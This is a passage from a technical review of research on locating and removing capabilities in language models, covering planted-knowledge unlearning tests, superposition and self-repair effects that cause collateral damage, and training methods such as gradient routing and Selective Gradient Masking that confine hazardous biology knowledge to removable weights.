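LACUNA's oracle uses gradient difference, a different algorithm from the three existing methods it is compared with. It also changes only 15% of the weights, which might limit collateral loss wherever those weights are. Boglioni and colleagues do not report running gradient difference on a random site of the same size or on all the weights. The results therefore cannot show how much of the oracle's success came from the right site, the algorithm or changing fewer weights.

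The location of the retained facts could matter as much. In LACUNA, the personal data to keep went into different weights from the data to forget, so the oracle could hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues first taught their model about the retained authors using every weight, so the true site also held some of the knowledge they wanted to keep. Precise removal helps less when the target and its neighbours share weights, as they probably do after normal training. This fits Wybitul and colleagues' finding that entangled representations increase collateral damage.

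Removing a capability at the right site may therefore do little to protect other abilities but still make the removal harder to reverse. LACUNA's email results suggest this, and the example of neurons A and B offers a possible explanation. But the evidence is limited, because the advantage disappears for numbers and may be partly due to the algorithm.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, make a cleaner comparison. They also planted facts at known sites, and a map identified those sites almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale as LACUNA's. Yet removing a fact at the site that stored it worked better for only 17 of 36 facts. Removal through LoRA, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36. The result depended heavily on where the engineer intervened but not on where the fact was stored, as with the layers that Hase and colleagues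 edited.

Qian and colleagues therefore choose sites by the predicted effect of changing them. For each value vector, they use gradients to estimate what a small unlearning step would do, and compute

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R the predicted damage to the retain set, P the predicted damage to other protected behaviour, and N the change on neutral text. As in selective pruning, ε is a small constant. Suppose vectors A and B both have an N of 1 and a P of 0. A has an F of 5 and an R of 4, while B has an F of 3 and an R of 0.5. A scores about 1 and B about 2.5, so B is the better choice even though A is more involved in the target.

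The best site also depended on the algorithm. In a test based on TOFU, only about 14% of the vectors chosen for either NPO or SimNPO were chosen for both, so no single map of where the knowledge lies could have been right for both algorithms.

On LACUNA, Qian and colleagues used the same objective and the same number of weights for every site. When the objective was NPO or SimNPO, their method beat the chosen rivals in all six comparisons. With gradient difference, the objective that the oracle used, the ranking varied with the kind of data, and several rivals still beat their method in the main test. Part of the gain may also come from a step that can try five versions of the site late in the run and keep the best. These results suggest that the choice of site can matter, but not that the true site is the best one. They are not a direct test of this, because value vectors are much coarser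 than LACUNA's scattered weights.

### What planted knowledge can show

Planting knowledge at a chosen site lets researchers test a map against a known location. They have no good way to establish the location of knowledge learned normally. If they use one map to locate it and then grade another map against the first, they learn only whether the two maps agree.

A limitation of this design is that the planted site is artificial. In normal training, the gradients determine where knowledge is stored, and this may give different parts of the network different roles, such as looking up facts and extracting them. A random sample of weights has no such role. Lee and colleagues drew both the true site and the random site from the whole network, so the two contained a similar mix of early and late layers. Their result shows that particular value vectors are interchangeable, but the experiment could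 not have detected an advantage for particular layers. Guo and colleagues could therefore be right that lookup layers are a better place to intervene, even if it doesn't matter which neurons an engineer picks within them.

LACUNA comes closer to a best case for removal, because the target and the retained personal data are in separate weights and the site is known exactly. In an ordinary model, the data isn't separated this way and the engineer doesn't know the exact site. If the oracle's results hold up, they are better evidence for separating knowledge during training than for mapping it afterwards.

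An experiment to settle the question would take fairly little new work, because LACUNA already provides the models and the planted sites. The main addition would be to run gradient difference at random sites that also contain 15% of the weights, with the learning rate tuned separately for each site. Some of these sites should avoid the weights that hold the retained personal data and others should include them, to show how much of the oracle's advantage comes from avoiding those weights. Researchers would also need to compare the sites at equal levels of forgetting, include an adjacent set with the same kind of personal data, and repeat the relearning test over many seeds.

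If the true site did no better than the random ones on any of these tests, there would be little reason to map a network before retraining it. If it did better only on relearning, mapping would be worthwhile for developers who publish a model's weights, since anyone can retrain those, but it would not prevent collateral loss. An advantage on the adjacent set would come closest to the purpose of Penfield's maps.

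Researchers should then run the same comparison on hazardous knowledge that a model learned normally, using lookup layers, other mapped sites and random sites of equal size. The true site is unknown in this case, so a failure could again mean either that the map is wrong or that the choice of site doesn't affect the damage. But if removal at mapped sites clearly did less damage than removal at random sites, the map would be useful even if nobody knew whether it showed where the knowledge was stored.

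## Where function is spread across components

Unless engineers place a capability at a chosen site, it can end up in components that also do other work, or in several components that can replace one another. Removing every component on a correct map may then do a lot of damage to that other work, or may leave the capability intact because other components take over.

### Several features in one neuron

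Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms or proper names, depending on the context.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. This works because most features are absent from any given text, so overlapping features rarely occur together and interfere.

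The cost of removing such directions is easy to calculate. Let f be the direction of a feature to keep, with length 1. Suppose the engineer removes k directions, u₁ to u_k, that are at right angles to one another and each have a cosine of c with f. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The removal takes away the part of f that lies along each of them:

f′ = f − cu₁ − cu₂ − … − cu_k

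A later component that reads the feature by multiplying the activation by f used to get 1. It now gets

f·f′ = 1 − kc²

Removing five directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with a kept feature reduces that feature's readout to 0.55. The feature loses almost half its signal even if the map locates all five directions correctly. A neuron that needs a signal of 0.6 to respond would no longer respond to the feature.

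| Cosine with the kept feature | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.016 (typical of random directions among 4,096 dimensions) | 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Removing one feature's direction hardly affects unrelated features, because random directions in a large model are almost at right angles to each other. It damages features that point in similar directions, which probably include those for related subjects.

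The engineer could instead remove only the part of each direction that is at right angles to f. The kept feature then loses nothing, and the readout of each target direction falls to c², or 0.09, instead of zero. This is a good tradeoff when there is one feature to protect. But if there are more features than dimensions, the features to keep will usually span the whole space, so every direction the engineer might remove overlaps with at least one of them. AlphaEdit has this problem, so it has to treat directions that the protected facts use only slightly as free to change.

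*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is rare in most training data, so it may well be among the features that overlap most, though this is only a guess. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition itself is expected to carry over from toy models to real networks, but that it is much less certain whether the geometry will.

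The maps of different tasks often share components. Sparing the shared components and removing only those exclusive to the target did not prevent collateral loss in Li and Subramani's tests, at least with pieces as large as heads and whole feed-forward blocks. They split the maps of each pair of tasks into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task, and removed each part separately. For every task except addition, removing the shared part did the most damage. Removing a task's exclusive components mostly damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, but the other tasks still lost 25%.

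### Memorised text and arithmetic

Two abilities can also share parts of a network even when their subjects are unrelated. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, where they tried to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training data.

Researchers sorted directions in a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change in that direction. A single memorised passage has very high curvature in a few directions, because a small change there stops the model from reciting it. But each passage uses different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the direction that only one passage needs ranks far below the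 shared one. Low curvature, when averaged over enough text, therefore marks the directions that few texts use.

The procedure had four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the activations that go in and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions among the inputs (v₁, v₂, …) and among the gradients (u₁, u₂, …), with their strengths μ and λ.
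3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of directions. The size of each piece is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They did this to two of the matrices in each feed-forward block of layers 23 to 25. The method needs no forget set, although they did use memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. These are the shares of its original performance that the model kept:

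| Ability | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was mainly to calculation. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, it kept only 40% of its original score, well below the range in the table. Factual recall declined most for rare kinds of fact. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed.

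The comparison with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a forget set to train a mask over individual weights, helps to explain the result:

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
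| TriviaQA (facts) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Sports understanding | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both methods made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about the same amount, so general damage doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic. The curvature edit removed far more of the quotations, which neither method had trained on, and it hurt arithmetic more. BalancedSubnet preserved arithmetic but damaged other abilities, such as judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. An edit can therefore suppress particular passages without losing much arithmetic. Removing the general ability to recite is harder, because arithmetic seems to use some of the same weights.

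Merullo and colleagues do not know why. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorised quotations, or precise calculation may need narrow directions that the model uses for few other texts. The researchers also do not claim that the memorised passages are permanently removed, since further training may bring them back.

Nobody would have put arithmetic in an adjacent set for historical quotations, so a set chosen by subject would have missed most of this collateral loss.

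### Backups and counterweights

In the cases so far, removal did more damage than intended. Self-repair reduces the damage seen in a test, because later components partly compensate for the one the engineer switched off.

The first known example is in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as one in which Mary gives John the apple. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Researchers measure success by the margin between the raw scores of the right and wrong names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the three heads. By that test, the heads account for only 11% of the margin, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that they hardly matter.

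Eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original output, the margin fell by a further 0.57, bringing the loss to about 0.85, or a third of the original margin. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Earlier work had found several causes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair in this task to two heads that normally reduce the score of whatever name the model is about to give. If the signal for that name weakens, these heads suppress it less. The same year, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers compensate for one another in a larger model and called this the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that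 models of different sizes and families partly compensate when many of the individual heads in later layers are removed.

A network can seem to repair itself after a removal even when no other component switches on. If a main head adds 3 to the margin and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the main head adds, their combined contribution is 2. Without the main head, the later head has nothing to subtract, so their contribution is 0. Removing the main head therefore lowers the margin by 2, although that head contributed 3, and the difference of 1 looks like repair.

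Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in the neurons that mattered most. If λ is the strength of that signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), they found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

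E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it supports the answer more as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well, whereas a backup that activates only after a failure should give a flat line and then a jump.

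They selected these components for their obvious connection to words like "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the data from Gong and colleagues fit the same pattern. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew step by step as more of the main heads were removed. If a counterweight is already active in the intact model, an engineer can in principle measure it before removing anything.

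Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 to the margin in each of six Pythia models. They then repeated the removal while holding selected backup and suppressing heads at their original output.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost with those heads held fixed |
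|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads made the margin slightly larger, so a removal test would make them look useless or even harmful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output lost about two-thirds of the contribution that was removed. A map of a larger model should therefore understate the importance of the main heads less.

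The 12-billion model still has backups, however. Holding only the selected backup heads fixed caused a further loss of 0.30, and it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion model. An engineer who wanted to remove the backups too would have to cut in many more places. These results come from one simple task in a model family from 2023, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

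Self-repair can mislead an engineer in two ways. If the capability being removed has backups, deleting the mapped components leaves much of it in place, and the engineer has to cut more. If a capability that should be kept has backups, deleting one of its main components barely changes its score, so the deletion appears safe. But that deletion may use up the spare capacity, and the next one then does damage that neither would have done alone.

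### Components that matter only together

Testing components one at a time gives the right total only if their effects add up. The table shows three invented arrangements of components A and B, with the points of accuracy that each removal costs:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work independently | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
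| B needs the output of A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The interaction is the loss from removing both components minus the sum of their separate losses. It is 0 in the first row, −20 in the second and +20 in the third. A map made by removing one component at a time overstates the combined loss for the pair in the second row and omits the pair in the third.

Components in real networks can compensate for each other or depend on each other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. Feed-forward block 2 partly compensates for blocks 1 and 3, so in each of these pairs, one block matters more once the other is gone. Blocks 1 and 3 are each less effective without the other. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell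 Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways in a model of single cells. Removing both features in a pair always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Better methods for testing one component at a time cannot fix this. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) planted known effects among 64 artificial components, including one that appeared only when two components changed together. Patching single components missed the paired effects, and so did several gradient methods, because no sum of separate effects can represent a product of two. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found the same problem in language models, where three attention heads used in the task with the two names showed almost no effect when patched singly but contributed clearly in pairs.

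Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that does nothing while the main component works can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never does anything. No score based on those measurements can distinguish the two, so the engineer has to remove the main component first and then measure again.

Testing every pair is one option, but it is expensive. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set S of main heads that the engineer already suspects, and score every other head u by

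growth = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is present

For the three main heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations. The score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When the method started from three wrong heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore depends heavily on knowing the main heads. It is also much less precise outside this well-studied case. In tests on several mechanisms, growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 instances, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

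### Evidence that some functions are compact

Some functions are concentrated in a few components, so mapping is not hopeless. The heads for mathematics are one example. Ahmad and colleagues found a more extreme one in the true-or-false task. In Llama 3 8B, giving a single neuron the value it has for the opposite answer removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. In three other models, doing the same to two neurons removed 54 to 57%. However, reversing a signal is a stronger intervention than deleting it, and close to half of the preference still remained.

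Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used gradients to find the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most, then replaced those neurons' activations and measured performance on every other task.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
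|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

This is strong evidence that large models separate broad abilities. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, and the pattern held in all six models. But removing a narrower ability is likely to damage related ones. The middle column measures damage to *other* tasks in the same domain, and ablating the neurons for one formal task typically reduced accuracy on another by about a third. An engineer could probably remove formal reasoning and keep grammar, but removing arithmetic while keeping code would be much harder. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology is also a problem within a single domain.

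Researchers have not found a simple rule for which functions will be compact. Several possible predictors point in different directions:

Han and colleagues report that GPT-2 separates language from everything else but does not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. GPT-2 also cannot do those reasoning tasks, so this lack of separation may be due to its limited ability rather than its size. Bair and colleagues report that larger models localise more, but their mathematics results give this little support. Longer training may make functions less compact. Li and Subramani followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that the share of components common to examples of the same task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, then declined.

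*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) tentatively reports more compact circuits for algorithmic tasks than for natural language, while Han and colleagues found that language neurons were the most selective. These findings can both be true, because a function may need many neurons that do little else. Arithmetic, by contrast, depends on so few attention heads that deleting five ruins it, but its performance still fell sharply when Merullo and colleagues removed memorised text.

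The clearest predictor of localised function is training that forces most weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error, and deleting those circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models have a recognisable role, unlike in ordinary models. Sparse training helps a developer who is about to train a model, but not one who already has a dense model.

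### Measuring spread before removing anything

An engineer with an ordinary model has to measure the function in question. Most of these checks cost only computing time.

| Measurement | Suggests a compact function | Suggests a spread one |
|---|---|---|
| Damage as more components go | Large loss after a few, then little more | Loss builds up slowly |
| Reuse: share of an example's important components that are on the task's map | High | Low |
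| Specificity gap against neighbouring tasks | Large | Near zero |
| Overlap of target directions with features to keep | Sum of squared cosines near 0 | Sum well above 0 |
| Activation of the target weights by texts to keep | No higher than for ordinary text | Clearly higher |
| Joint loss divided by the sum of separate losses | Near 1 | Well above 1, which indicates backups |

An engineer needs to measure both reuse and the specificity gap, since Li and Subramani's maps did well on one or the other but never on both. The gap is the target's loss from removing its own map, minus its average loss from removing other tasks' maps, so it depends heavily on which other tasks are chosen. Suppose removing the map for dangerous virology, the target, lowers the target's score by 40 points, while removing the map for ordinary virology lowers it by 35 and removing the map for French grammar lowers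 it by 2. The gap is 38 points against French and 5 against ordinary virology. The average of 21.5 hides the small gap against ordinary virology, so an engineer should check the most closely related task separately.

The gap measures damage only to the target, so the engineer should also remove the target's map and score each neighbour.

The earlier formula predicts the collateral loss from overlap between directions. If the target directions are at right angles to one another, the engineer squares each one's cosine with the feature to keep and adds up the results. This can reveal a problem, but in practice it can't rule one out, because that would require knowing the direction of every feature worth protecting.

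The activation check comes from Merullo and colleagues and does not require anyone to guess which subjects are related. If C is the part of the weights that the engineer plans to remove and x is an activation entering it, the ratio is

‖C x from the task‖ / ‖C x from ordinary text‖

They found that arithmetic activated the low-curvature weights more strongly than ordinary text did, while questions with a supplied source activated them far less than memorised passages did. Ranking the tasks they compared by this activation closely matched ranking them by damage after the edit. An engineer could run the same check on hundreds of abilities, including ones with no obvious link to the target, and then thoroughly test those that score highest.

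The last row of the table requires at least one joint removal. In the GPT-2 example the ratio was 1.9, but only because researchers already knew which heads were backups. If the engineer had removed only the three main heads, they would have missed most of the effect. It therefore helps to remove the mapped components and then map the network again, as Pochinkov and Schoots did after each round of pruning. If important components that were missing from the first map keep appearing, the function has backups and the first map was incomplete, even if every component on it was correct.

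None of these measurements has an established threshold. Merullo and colleagues compared their measurement with actual collateral loss, but only for one kind of removal in one model family.

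## Training a network so that a capability sits in one place

Before training a model, a developer can choose where a capability will sit instead of having to search for it later. During training, each text changes the model's weights through its gradient, and the developer can block any part of that gradient. If the developer lets biology texts change only a small reserved group of weights, most of what the model learns from them should end up in that group, and deleting the group should remove it.

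### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Ordinary training changes each weight by a small multiple of its gradient. Gradient routing adds a mask m, so that in simplified form

change in weight = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate. As in masked unlearning, m is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest, but here it also depends on the text. The network still uses all its components to read the text, so the mask restricts only what it learns.

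In one test, gradients from the word "California" could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream across 13 layers of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, that dimension had also picked up related knowledge that nobody had labelled. The words most closely tied to it included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients had never been restricted.

In a second test, Cloud and colleagues targeted virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially did more damage to the model's handling of ordinary text. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After that and some retraining on two of the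 hazardous texts, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The deleted neurons had held at least some of the virology knowledge, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on them.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with that dependence by making the network practise without the reserved part. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), has four steps:

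1. Reserve a small part of every layer. In their largest model, which has 254 million parameters, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons.
2. Sort the training texts into those that a classifier labels as the target, those it confidently labels as something else, and the rest, which count as unlabelled.
3. Train the model with a different rule for each group, as in the table below.
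4. Set all the reserved weights to zero.

| Training text | What the network uses to read it | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Everything | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Everything except the reserved part, which is set to zero | The other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Everything | All weights |

The method in the second row simulates the deletion throughout training by regularly switching off the reserved part while the network predicts ordinary text. The other weights therefore learn to predict that text without it.

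SGTM also applies its mask at a different point. The 2024 version blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations. This cut off part of the learning signal for earlier layers, and it still let target texts change the matrices that write a layer's output into the residual stream. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then discards the ones for weights that the text may not change. When Shilov and colleagues trained both versions on Wikipedia, the 2024 version did much worse, finishing about where a model trained on filtered data had been after 20% of its training.

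### Absorption

Data filtering, which leaves texts labelled as teaching a dangerous subject out of training, seems simpler than gradient routing, but the labels are never complete. An article on medicine can teach a good deal of biology, and if the filter misses it, the model learns from it in the usual way. Gradient routing handles missed texts better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

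The proposed explanation is that training on labelled texts first creates features in the reserved part that are useful for the whole subject. These features then help predict unlabelled texts on the same subject, which leaves little error for the other weights to learn from.

Suppose a model has two weights, a in the reserved part and b elsewhere, and its prediction on any biology text is a + b. The correct prediction is 1, and both weights start at 0. Labelled texts can change only a, and suppose they raise it to 0.9. An unlabelled biology text can then change both weights, but the remaining error is only 0.1. If the correction is split equally, a rises to 0.95 and b to 0.05, so deleting a leaves a prediction of only 0.05. Under data filtering, the developer would discard the labelled texts, so the error would still be 1 when training on the unlabelled ones began. The model would then learn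 the whole correction in weights that are never deleted.

The order of the texts matters in this simple model. If labelled and unlabelled texts had alternated from the start, b would have ended at about a third. Real networks probably do better, because a neuron that already responds to biology is more active on new biology texts, and more active neurons get larger updates.

Absorption also requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled texts. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one at a time. The module for the labelled texts never ran on the unlabelled ones, so the other module learned the subject too. Removal with DEMix failed unless every target text had a label.

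Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the weights that remain after deletion. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

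Spanish is an easy capability to isolate, though, because many of its words never occur in English stories. The direct evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. But it changed the other weights almost as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

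### How SGTM compares with filtering

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models had the same compute budget.

To make the errors comparable, each one is converted to a penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do as badly as the altered model. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would match the altered one after 62% of its training.

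| Method | Biology (should be high) | Adjacent subjects (should be low) | General knowledge (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering is used to train on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it had a 5% penalty on general knowledge and a far larger one on subjects related to biology.

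Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM has the better retain–forget trade-off because, at any given error on the protected subjects, its error on biology is higher. Their curves support this, but they compare a fully trained SGTM model with a filtered model only partway through training. At the end of training, the weak filter had kept more of the general and adjacent knowledge than SGTM and removed nearly as much biology. A developer with labels this good might reasonably choose the weak filter.

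The case for SGTM is stronger when labels are inaccurate. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied how much Spanish the classifier caught and how much English it flagged by mistake. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the classifier caught every Spanish text and filtering matched it. SGTM also damaged English more than filtering did, but this difference was largest when the classifier was accurate and shrank as it got worse. Real classifiers can be poor, and Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target texts, but 56% of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it would discard over 8% of the training data.

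SGTM did well in the relearning test, which retrained every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the model was as good at biology as an unfiltered one.

| Model | Training steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

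The filtered models are close to the control that relearning tests on large models usually lack. The SGTM model took about as long as the filtered models to relearn biology, which is good evidence that the knowledge was gone rather than suppressed. The SGTM model also had slightly worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early at the same level of general knowledge. SGTM still roughly matched the weak filter. Its error on biology fell faster at first, however, so some of the removal was probably shallow.

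Much of SGTM's final result came from preventing the model from learning biology, as filtering does, rather than from gathering the capability in one place and cutting it out. An appendix reports that the model's penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, evidently because the reserved part was too small, or the masks too strict, for the model to learn the subject properly.

A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology texts also train the embeddings and some of the output matrices. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version comes closer to putting the capability in one removable place, but the removal was less complete.

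### Testing entanglement directly

SGTM also made it possible to test why unlearning damages other knowledge. Researchers usually suspect entanglement, but earlier studies compared different data or different unlearning methods on the same model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model.

They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. The ordinary training had to come first because even a few SGTM steps scattered throughout training would have separated biology strongly, through absorption. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards.

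To check that this worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 biology articles and 1,024 articles on other subjects, which gave two clouds of points. By all three measures of the distance between the clouds, more SGTM moved biology further from the rest. The largest increase in distance came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two groups, one with the clouds mixed and one with them separated.

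They then applied three unlearning methods (weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularisation), none of which used the location of the reserved weights. They compared the models when the error on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Loss of retained ability in the most separated models, compared with the ordinary model | Loss in adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
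| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping uncertainty ranges | Same order, with overlapping ranges |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result. With RMU, the ratio is as large, but the losses are only about a hundredth of those under weight divergence regularisation, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the separated group. Weight divergence regularisation does not use the biology texts, which may be why separating them helped it least.

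Adjacent subjects are the harder test, because none of the methods used them in training. SGTM had also separated biology from these subjects only about two-thirds as much as from general ones. Weighted gradient ascent still did only a quarter of the damage there, which is encouraging. The other two methods provide little evidence either way.

Wybitul and colleagues point out that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement, and two other differences seem likely. More SGTM should also gather biology knowledge in the reserved weights, so the models probably differ in where that knowledge is as well as in how entangled it is. They may also have known different amounts of biology at the start, since the fully masked model that Shilov and colleagues trained had learned so little. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, but a rise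 of 0.4 may not represent the same loss of knowledge in a model that knew less.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral loss. It also fits the planted-knowledge experiments, in which removing knowledge from the weights that stored it worked well only when the facts to be kept were in other weights.

### Modules that developers can take out

Several groups have gone further and given each subject its own module.

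*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds four small modules to every feed-forward block of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module but trains the shared weights only half the time. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering the training data would need a separate run for each version.

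With complete labels, the method, GRAM, came close to filtering, and so did a simpler approach that trains a model without the four subjects and then adds a LoRA adapter for each. Roland and colleagues score removal by what fraction of an ordinary model's training it takes to reach the same error on the removed subject, so lower is better. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Unlike GRAM, LoRA also got worse when several adapters were on at once.

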